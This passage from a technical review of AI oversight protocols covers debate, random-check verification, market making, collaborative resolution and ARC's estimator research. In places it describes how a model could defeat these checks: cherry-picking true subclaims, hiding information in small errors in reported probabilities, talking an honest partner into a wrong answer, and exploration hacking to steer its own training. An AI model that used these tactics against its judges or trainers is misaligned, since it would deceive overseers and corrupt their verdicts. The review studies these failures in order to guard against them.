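Bob must also know whatever Alice knows. A reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the protocol assumes both have the same methods available, as two copies of one model would, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or her context. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, he expects that Bob will have no defence against some arguments. Prover-estimator debate therefore removes the need to find a hidden flaw only when neither side knows where it is.

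Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about human judges with a consistent bias, such as doubting every claim with an unpleasant tone. Alice chooses both the subclaims and the path through them, so she could steer the debate towards contradictory judgements. Bob would then lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by being inconsistent. Irving answered that such a bias can make the full argument unreliable even before debate shortens it, and that a better protocol may be able to correct only some kinds of bias.

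### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1, 3 or 8 billion parameters) to play both prover and estimator in debates over multiple-choice questions about long passages. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch. Stronger models stood in for the human judge.

The training barely worked. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its probabilities did not steadily improve. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every one a probability of about 50%, although it had access to the passage.

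Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training does not produce the behaviour that the theory's incentives should encourage, and they doubt that scale alone explains the failure. Their experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because a prover that barely changed cannot show what a capable one would learn. They list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among its limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. But the estimator did not learn to give reliable probabilities even though the stronger models supplied the truth of each subclaim, which would not happen in real use.

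### Whether probabilities cure the counting bias

The bias in the 300-term debate came from a lopsided selection of true terms. Bob uses his probabilities to express doubt about subclaims, but none of the subclaims was false.

Prover-estimator debate could even make the bias worse. Suppose the true total is 0 and Alice claims that it exceeds 10. Bob gives her claim a probability of 0%, and she says that this is too low. She supports it with 50 subclaims, each saying that a different term is worth +2. All of them are true, so an honest Bob gives each one 100%. If the agreed rule adds up the listed terms and counts the rest as zero, the total comes to 100 and her claim is counted as true. Alice gets the full reward for that round, and Bob could have avoided the loss only by saying that a false claim was true.

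The theorem rules this out by assuming that the agreed rule gives the correct answer whenever the answers to the subclaims are correct. A list of favourable terms does not meet that condition. Alice could instead claim that the first 150 terms add up to at least 5 and the other 150 to at least 6. These two subclaims cover every term, so if the true total is 0, there is at least one false subclaim for Bob to doubt.

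Requiring the subclaims to settle the claim therefore fixes the counting bias, but somebody has to enforce that requirement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* assumes that people can easily verify that it is met. They can when the subclaims cover two ranges that together contain 300 terms. In one of the paper's examples, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers in a field support it. This rule is sound if the subclaims cover all those papers, but if Alice chooses which papers to list, she can win the vote by accurately reporting a biased selection. On a policy question, the judge may have no list of considerations to compare with hers.

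Probabilities do help when there are too many terms for anyone to add up. Alice's totals for the two ranges would then be guesses, and an equally ignorant Bob could give them suitably uncertain probabilities. A dishonest Alice would gain almost nothing, whereas in the earlier debate the high side gained with every exchange. But an honest Alice would not know whether her subclaims were true either, so the theorem's guarantee would not apply to her, and the verdict would be uninformative instead of biased.

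A debater's choice of arguments can also matter when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater often has many ways to win and can choose among them for some other purpose. In a dispute about whether a type of drug works, for instance, it could win by citing sound trials that all make one manufacturer look good.

In the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice reports probabilities, the judge overlooks small errors in her reports. She can therefore alter each one slightly to convey information about a question nobody asked. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over many rounds, which narrows the range of reports Alice can give without being caught but makes more work for the judge.

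## Rejecting arguments that small errors could overturn

In prover-estimator debate, Bob protects himself against a hidden flaw by giving suitable probabilities, but the theory offers no practical way to choose them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) replaces the probabilities with a random check. Alice splits her claim into subclaims. Bob then either shows that just a few errors in them would overturn her conclusion, or picks a subclaim at random to dispute, so he does not need to know which one is false.

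### One check on a majority vote

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published studies support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support it, so at least 17 of the 66 she cites do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a false citation is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. In general, if Alice says that two thirds of the studies support a false claim, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those she cites. One random check therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her, and eleven independent checks catch her more than 95% of the time.

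If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, a single false citation could decide the result. Checking one citation might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the false one, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets Bob win by pointing out how narrow the margin is.

| Studies Alice cites, of 99 | Fewest false citations if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds one | Sensitivity |
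|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 51 | 2 | 4% | 25.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is 1 divided by the chance of finding a false citation. It falls quickly as the margin grows, so Alice needs only a few more studies to make her argument much easier to check.

### Stability and fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity extends this measure to any rule that combines subclaims. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers to them would reverse her conclusion. When she cites 66 studies, any 17 of them form a sensitive block.

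Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block B add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims in each sensitive block B.

Bob gives each of the 66 studies a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. He then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

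This works because, if Alice's false answers led her to a false conclusion, correcting them would reverse it. They therefore form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. If the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

The weights can be unequal. Suppose a drug deserves approval if it is safe and at least two of three trials show that it works. Alice says that it is safe and all three trials succeeded. If Bob picked among her four subclaims with equal probability, he would find a false safety claim only 25% of the time. If he instead gives safety a weight of 1 and each trial a weight of 1/2, he picks safety 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. He then has at least a 40% chance of finding a false answer, whether Alice lied about safety or about two of the trials.

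The stability number ρ in prover-estimator debate describes the same property by limiting how much errors in a dishonest Bob's probabilities can grow from the subclaims to the conclusion. With 66 true citations, Bob can pick 17 at random to call false. He then gives each citation only a 26% chance of being false but treats the claim as certain to fail, so the error grows by a factor of 3.9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that stability and fractional block sensitivity are equivalent. The most efficient way to spread doubt over sensitive blocks solves

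max Σ w_B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks containing each subclaim,

where w_B is the weight on block B. By a standard theorem of linear programming, this maximum equals the minimum total weight that Bob needs for his random check. The two protocols can therefore handle the same class of arguments.

### Repeating the check over several levels

The full protocol has five steps:

1. Alice answers the original question.
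2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers do not imply what she said about the claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it exceeds a fixed limit ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob uses his weights to pick a subclaim at random. Alice must defend her answer to it, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d levels of splitting, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

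If Alice's original answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of picking another false answer, so over d levels he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64.

An honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. In this example, the judge catches a lie with 95% probability after 191 debates, and becomes ten times less likely to miss it with every further 146 or so. On questions of length n, about ρᵈ log n debates make the chance of missing a lie smaller than any chosen power of 1/n.

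The table compares three kinds of argument, each with 99 subclaims per split and three levels.

| What each split requires | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, with two thirds claimed true | 4 | 64 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 claimed true | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 true | 99 | 970,299 |

The last figure, 99³, is also the number of statements at the bottom of the fully written argument. Random checking therefore saves a lot of work if a clear majority of these statements must be true, but none if they all must be. Alice also has to answer only 297 subclaims in each debate.

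The theorem treats the person's final answer as correct by definition. Real people make mistakes, and rejecting Alice after one loss magnifies the effect of those mistakes. If people misjudged 1% of the final subclaims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 debates 85% of the time. If three people judged each subclaim and their mistakes were independent, taking the majority answer would lower the error rate to 0.03% and her chance of losing at least one debate to about 6%.

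### What Bob no longer has to do

Bob now only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, whereas under the older rules he had to find the flaw himself. If neither debater can tell which of Alice's citations are false, Bob is as likely to pick a false one as he would be if the false ones were easy to spot. A dishonest Alice therefore no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaws are hard to find.

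The guarantee also holds in the worst case, meaning for every individual question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. If Alice lied on ten important questions out of 10,000, each lie would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of being exposed. The judge still has to repeat the debates, because a single debate on each question could miss all ten lies about 85% of the time.

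Li and colleagues also show that following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy, meaning that it works whatever the other debater does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to each Alice as he does in prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou's estimator did not learn to give reliable probabilities, but in the new protocol an ordinary program could do Bob's job. The calculation is easy for a majority vote but could be slow for a complicated rule, because q subclaims can have nearly 2^q sensitive blocks.

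Alice still has the difficult task of finding a stable argument and answering every subclaim in it correctly. Random checks also cannot show that a list of accurately described studies is biased, so someone must still verify that the subclaims settle the claim, as in prover-estimator debate.

### Why a better protocol would need more information

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, where the only way to learn how people will answer a question is to ask them.

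The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker. It gives them the whole argument and lets them choose each question in light of earlier answers. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any checker that asks m questions there is another possible set of human judgements that reverses the conclusion. If Alice behaves the same way in both cases, the checker's probability of accepting her claim differs between them by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that errs with probability at most ε in either case must therefore ask at least

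(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, that is 58 questions, compared with 191 in the repeated debates.

The alternative judgements are hard to detect because they differ from the original ones only on a sensitive block that the checker is unlikely to examine. A dishonest Bob uses the same method in prover-estimator debate to spread a small amount of doubt across many claims.

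The bound counts both the questions the judge puts to people and the questions Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say. So it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which needs only one human answer but may require Bob to check every step.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

The protocol can reject a true claim because the evidence is closely divided. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 studies support the claim and ρ is 4. If Alice reports 50, she loses immediately. To pass the sensitivity test, she would have to cite at least 66 studies, including 16 that do not support the claim, and one check would catch her 24% of the time. If only 49 studies supported the claim, the same report would contain 17 false citations, and one check would catch her 26% of the time. A few checks cannot distinguish these cases, although the claim is true in the first and false in the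 second.

In a single one-level debate, Alice would therefore do better to exaggerate than to report the true count. Repeating the debate removes this incentive, because eleven checks would catch the exaggeration about 95% of the time. But repeating it also leaves her little chance of winning with the correct answer, so a loss does not show that her claim is false.

Long proofs have the same problem. If all 100 steps of a proof must be right, its sensitivity is 100. Repeatedly halving a proof does not help. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but it takes ten levels of splitting to get from a proof of 1,024 steps down to single steps. Bob may then reach a single false step only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, so checking every step once would be less work.

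Rejecting a false proof is much easier if Alice knows where it goes wrong. If she says that step 37 is false and the other 99 are true, only reversing her answer about step 37 would reverse her conclusion, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob must pick that step. The protocol can therefore accept a correct objection to a long proof but reject a correct defence of one, so its errors on such questions tend to be rejections of true claims.

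Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural when each subclaim depends on imprecise human judgement. It is harder to justify for a mathematical proof, where each step may be almost certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use debate for the rest. A long proof would then count as one subclaim, but this would not help with a long legal or historical argument that nobody can express formally.

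It is unclear how often debaters can avoid delicate arguments. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes suggested that honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find cases where a model knows something without having a short, stable argument for it. She gave the example of unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without example translations. Jacob Pfau proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the judge unable to see the proof. He was unsure what independent evidence would look like there.

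Changing an argument's form can also make it stable but useless. Irving noted that an algebraic encoding could supply plenty of independent evidence for any claim, but Alice might not know whether the new subclaims were true. The theorem therefore requires that an honest Alice be able to answer them.

### Checking a single AI system

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the opponent. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. That objection is weaker against Li and colleagues' protocol, because Bob's task there is mechanical. Chen and colleagues also use random checks to guard against false answers.

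Their method applies to robust computations, whose result stays the same if at most a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. In its most efficient version:

1. The AI system carries out the whole computation and records every question for a person, with the answer it expects.
2. It sends the verifier a short code that prevents it from changing the record later.
3. It proves cryptographically that the recorded answers lead to its result.
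4. The verifier picks random entries from the record and checks them with people.

If a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, about 300 checks find an error with 95% probability, however long the record is. But this method samples all entries equally, so in the example of 99 studies it would find a false entry at least 17% of the time, compared with 26% when Bob checks only the studies Alice cites. The AI system must also complete a computation specified in advance, whereas Alice can work out her argument during the debate and expand only the parts Bob picks.

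In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) made the checks more efficient by returning the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. They tested the method with the digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment. The verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, even for computations that used it up to 67 million times. However, the method saved running time only when a computation used the classifier more than about seven million times.

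Both methods still require robustness. Chen and colleagues suggest obtaining it through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes but does not make a long proof robust. If three people judge each of 100 steps, two wrong answers about the same step can still overturn the result. Two errors in 300 answers is a smaller fraction than the one in 100 that could overturn it with a single judge per step.

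A verifier that has more information about the source of the answers can also check delicate arguments. Chen and colleagues give a method for answers that follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a small fraction of points, so one random check is very likely to expose a false one. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has a comparable formula for human judgement.

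Digital signatures offer another way around the limit. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) have the source sign each answer so that the AI system cannot change it. The verifier can then check a computation without consulting the source, even if one wrong answer would change the result. This suits a database that can sign answers automatically. But if the source is a person, they must first answer every question that comes up in the computation, which is the work that scalable oversight is supposed to avoid.

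## Changing how the arguments are searched for

The random check on Alice's subclaims works only if an honest Alice can find a stable argument, and no rule for judging arguments can make up for her failure to find one. Other proposals change what the AI systems search for, or how they are trained to search.

### Market making

Evan Hubinger proposed market making in 2020, in *AI safety via market making*. It replaces the two debaters with a predictor and a searcher. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

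1. The predictor gives the probability that a person will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The searcher looks for the argument that will change this probability most, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new probability.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the probability stops changing.
5. The person reads all the arguments and answers the question.

Training rewards the predictor for matching the person's final answer and the searcher for the size of each change. Afterwards the developer keeps only the predictor.

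The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the answer is yes, and a trader has an argument that will raise the probability of yes to 70%. A dollar buys 2.5 shares, which will be worth $1.75 once the trader reveals the argument. A steady price therefore suggests that nobody has an argument left that would move it.

Hubinger's scheme requires the searcher to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for its next reward. A searcher that planned ahead might release its information in small pieces to increase its total reward. Hubinger sees the wider range of arguments that the person hears as an advantage over debate. Debate presents the case for the two most convincing positions, whereas the searcher may argue for any position that would change the prediction. He accepts that people may still find some false arguments more convincing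 than any true one, in which case the predictor would correctly forecast a mistaken belief.

### Market making on a sum that keeps moving

The infinite series from the earlier sections provide a test. Assume that the person adds up the revealed terms and counts the rest as zero, that the predictor reports this running total, and that each argument reveals one term. The searcher gets the same reward for lowering the estimate as for raising it, so it always reveals the remaining term with the largest absolute value.

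This works well if every value is +1 or −1. The weights shrink along the series, so the largest remaining term is always the next one. The person therefore reads the series in order, and the estimate converges to the true sum.

It fails on the series that made debate's estimate go to infinity, in which a third of the values are 2 and the rest are −1. Suppose the weights are 1/x^(3/4) and the process stops when no remaining term would change the estimate by more than a chosen threshold.

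| Largest change still possible | Terms revealed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 32 | +1.5 |
| 0.01 | about 700 | +3.2 |
| 0.001 | about 15,000 | +6.9 |
| 0.0001 | about 325,000 | +14.9 |

A stricter stopping rule makes the estimate worse. A 2 exceeds the threshold about 2.5 times as far along the series as a −1 does, so the person hears about many 2s from a stretch whose −1s remain hidden. Each hidden term is tiny, but together they add up to several times the whole sum's standard deviation of about 2.3. After 2,000 terms, the average error is 4.2, compared with 3.1 for a debate with equal turns.

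If a single argument may reveal any number of terms, the procedure may never stop, because the hidden terms can always move this estimate far in either direction. A better predictor would anticipate these swings. Given the stopping point in advance, it could predict the person's final estimate at the start and never revise that prediction, but the prediction would be exactly as wrong as the person's final estimate.

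Readers of Hubinger's post raised two other difficulties. The first is that market making can need many more arguments than debate. Suppose a person can check only the sum of two numbers and wants the total of a long list. In a debate, an opponent can challenge a false claim about half of the list, so the number of exchanges grows with the logarithm of the list's length. In market making, the person has no reason to trust such a claim, so the number of arguments grows in proportion to the length. The reader who raised this compared debate to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to NP.

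Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. If the predictor is right about each half of the list, the person only has to add two numbers. The reader objected that many questions have no obvious smaller parts, and that wrong answers could then support each other in a circle. A predictor might cite its answer that 2 + 5 = 8 to support 8 − 5 = 2, and cite 8 − 5 = 2 to support 2 + 5 = 8.

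The second difficulty is that training may never converge. If the predictor always gave the right final answer, the searcher would get no reward. The searcher could do better by choosing arguments at random, because the predictor could not then predict what the person would hear. Hubinger answered that a properly myopic searcher would ignore how its behavior affects the predictor, but he acknowledged that ordinary training does not guarantee such myopia.

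*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the idea to language models, which trade claims at posted prices until the prices reach an equilibrium. The equilibrium prices reflect what the models collectively believe, including any errors they share.

### Resolving a disagreement together

Two systems working together to find the right answer could settle the dispute about 300 hidden terms by adding them up. Opposed debaters have no reason to do this if one of them would lose as a result. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which the systems are asked to find the truth together.

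Two models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, a premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer. This process is meant to leave the judge with only an agreed answer or one narrow point to verify.

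The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level. On each question, exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. Jiang and colleagues compared the procedure with a debate in which neither model could change its answer, with independent arguments from the two models, and with a judge working alone. The table shows the judges' accuracy, averaged over three sets of questions and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The last column gives the accuracy of the stronger model's first answer.

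| Models | Judge alone | Independent arguments | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average and in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and questions. The largest gain was 27.5 points, from 46.8% to 74.3%, with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking advising the weaker judge on science questions.

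Part of the gain reflects how badly debate did. A judge who tossed a coin between the two answers would have been right half of the time. Always accepting the stronger model's first answer would have beaten disagreement resolution on average. To remove the stronger model's advantage, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions where each model started out right about half of the time. Disagreement resolution then averaged about 59% and debate about 42%, so the discussion itself helped the judge.

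The judge contributed little to this improvement. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Nearly all of its errors were therefore cases in which the model that had been right gave up its answer, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. The models usually reported high confidence even when they settled on the wrong answer.

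A theorem in the paper shows that collaboration beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the models' confidence is reliable enough. The measure of reliability is β, the average squared gap between a model's confidence that an answer is right and the truth (1 or 0). The probability that both models end with the right answer is at least 1 − 8β, which guarantees nothing once β reaches 0.125. Averaged over all their recorded decisions, the four models had β values between about 0.24 and 0.27.

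The benefit of collaboration also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judges gained 6.3 points on average from collaboration instead of debate, while the two stronger groups of judges lost 3.7 and 2.8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can learn from the conflict between the two cases.

The procedure assumes that the models follow their instructions sincerely. Jiang and colleagues say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model, but they did not test one. A dishonest model could refuse to change its answer, which would leave the judge with an ordinary dispute. It could do more harm by persuading its honest partner to switch, because the judge would then hear nobody defend the truth. In debate, the partner would still have an incentive to object. Two copies of one model might also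 share a false belief from the start, which the experiment could not test because it left out questions on which the models initially agreed.

### Estimates whose errors nobody can predict

Market making stops when the predictor no longer expects to change its mind. Christiano and colleagues tried in 2024 to make a similar idea precise, their principle that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. They modelled it on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. Under that law, the average of tomorrow's forecasts, as judged today, equals today's forecast. For an estimator G, the requirement is

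G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π is a set of arguments about a quantity Y and Π′ is a part of that set.

In the example about the decimal digits of 20 square roots, the estimate of their sum starts at 90. Once someone calculates the digit of √101, the estimate becomes 85.5 plus that digit, which averages 90 over the ten possible digits, so the requirement holds. But if a searcher calculates all 20 digits and reveals only the largest, that digit averages about 8.9, and an estimator that simply adds it to 85.5 will give about 94.4 on average. The requirement covers arguments fixed in advance, and does not by itself determine how an estimator should respond when somebody has chosen the arguments after seeing their values.

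Even without a hostile searcher, the requirement proved hard to use. A program could satisfy it artificially by recognising questions about its own future estimates and returning whatever number satisfies the equation. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried requiring the errors to average to zero over a specified collection of problems and to be uncorrelated with other known quantities. The second condition matters because errors that average to zero can still be predictable. For example, if a and b each average zero and are unrelated, 3b is an unbiased estimate of 2a + 3b, but its error is 2a, which anyone who knows a can predict.

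This version also had problems. Combining two simple estimates by linear regression, the standard method, can require solving a counting problem at least as hard as any in NP. In another case, regression gave negative estimates for a quantity that could not be negative. The choice of problems to average over was also arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues still believed in the principle but had not found a formal version that satisfied them.

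### Charging an argument for its own surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed surprise accounting alongside this work as a way to score explanations. The score adds two quantities, both measured in bits: how many unexplained coincidences the explanation contains, and how surprising the facts remain once one accepts it.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the method with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs, although most of its gates look random.

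| Explanation | Cost of explanation | Surprise remaining | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate is an OR, and the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and an OR joins them | 23 | 0 | 23 |

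The last explanation is the best because a statement or its negation is always true. A search for the lowest total would select it over a list of all 256 results, which takes 256 bits.

Cherry-picked lists gain no advantage under the same score. In the earlier sum of 10,000 terms with random signs, if each revealed sign takes one bit to state and each hidden sign leaves one bit unexplained, the total is 10,000 bits whether an argument reveals no signs, all of them or only the 5,050 positive ones. If the signs followed a simple pattern, a short argument that identified it would score far better than any list.

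This is why Christiano and colleagues think surprise accounting would help people search for good arguments, though they also say it would not stop cherry-picked arguments from fooling an estimator. The score ranks arguments but does not change what the estimator does with them, so the 5,050 positive terms would still produce an estimate of 50.5 when the true sum is 1. An adversary also has no reason to look for a low score. A judge could reject every argument that scores badly, but if the signs are random, this would also exclude an honest list of all 10,000 terms.

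### Later work on estimators

ARC describes its later progress in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. It conjectures that, for any type of neural network, some method can use a network's internal workings to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as random sampling can, when performance is averaged over networks with random weights. This conjecture, called the Matching Sampling Principle, is now the centre of ARC's work. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does.

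The methods must not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. This rule prevents a selected sample from being treated as representative, but an estimator that follows it can still go wrong by adding up selected terms. The conjecture also concerns typical networks, and cherry-picked arguments are untypical by design. To handle trained networks, an estimator needs advice about the structure that training has put into them. ARC says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

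One part of the plan addresses a problem similar to that of obfuscated arguments. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, searching the finished network for an explanation would be hopeless. ARC therefore proposes to build the explanation during training, by recording each piece of structure as it appears in the network.

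### Arguments that training never tries

Reinforcement learning strengthens the arguments a debater happens to produce. If a debater produces the true, winning argument once in a million debates, there is a 90% chance it will not appear in 100,000 debates, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about three million. If a persuasive false argument appears once in a thousand debates, training will reinforce it long before the true one appears, even if both sides get the same number of attempts.

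The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters did not miss much better strategies during training. Without this evidence, a debater's stable success does not show that it plays the game well. A capable model might also deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training does not reinforce them, which is known as exploration hacking.

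Lechner and colleagues show theoretically how a debate with sound rules can fail if the debaters do not explore. In their model, a proposer gives an answer and argues for it, a responder replies, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters do not know in advance which arguments the judge will accept, and they never see the true answer.

In the simplest example, every round uses the same question, which has two possible answers, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. If the proposer uses the decisive argument, the judge returns the true answer whatever the responder does, but if the proposer uses the other one, the responder controls the verdict. An honest debater can therefore win on either side. A proposer with the true answer can use the decisive argument, and a responder can defeat a false answer whichever argument the proposer uses.

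The proposer starts with a random answer and argument, and changes them only after a loss. Suppose the responder always agrees with the proposer. A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the false answer and the argument that is not decisive. It then wins every round, so it never tries the decisive argument and is always wrong. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of wrong answers is at least 250, but the proposer loses at most 1.5 debates on average, so its record of wins doesn't reveal the problem.

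An agreeable responder counts as optimal if the goal is to minimise losses in the worst case. Against a proposer who always has a decisive argument, every responder loses every round, so all responders are equally good on this measure. Lechner and colleagues instead recommend minimising regret, which for the responder counts only the losses it could have avoided. A responder with no regret must object whenever an objection would succeed. The proposer then finds the true answer and the decisive argument after 1.5 losses on average. In general, the number of wrong answers cannot exceed the two debaters' combined regret, because each time the proposer gives a wrong answer, one of them suffers an avoidable loss.

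In ordinary training, even the agreeable responder would probably learn to object, because a single objection would win the round and training would reinforce it. The example requires both debaters to stop experimenting, which an exploration guarantee is meant to prevent.

Minimising regret does not always help. Lechner and colleagues describe a mixture of questions on which opposed debaters can be wrong half of the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Some of the questions have decisive arguments that follow no pattern, so any proposer will lose about half of those debates in the worst case. By this worst-case standard, a proposer does no worse if it also guesses forever on an easy question, even though a single verdict would reveal the answer, so the example is partly a criticism of worst-case goals. Lechner and colleagues also assume that the cooperating debaters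 share the aim of giving true answers, which is the same assumption of sincerity that Jiang and colleagues make.

Wrong verdicts do more damage to this kind of learning than to ordinary learning from examples. Suppose debaters with a perfect judge would make at most d mistakes. Lechner and colleagues show that k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, even if the debaters cooperate. An ordinary learner, which sees the correct answer after each guess except for k false ones, can keep its mistakes close to k over a long run. With d = 20 and k = 100, ignoring constant factors, the debaters could be forced to make about 2,000 mistakes, while the ordinary learner could keep its mistakes to somewhat more than 100. These are worst cases, but judges in the experiments with language models and people often gave wrong verdicts.
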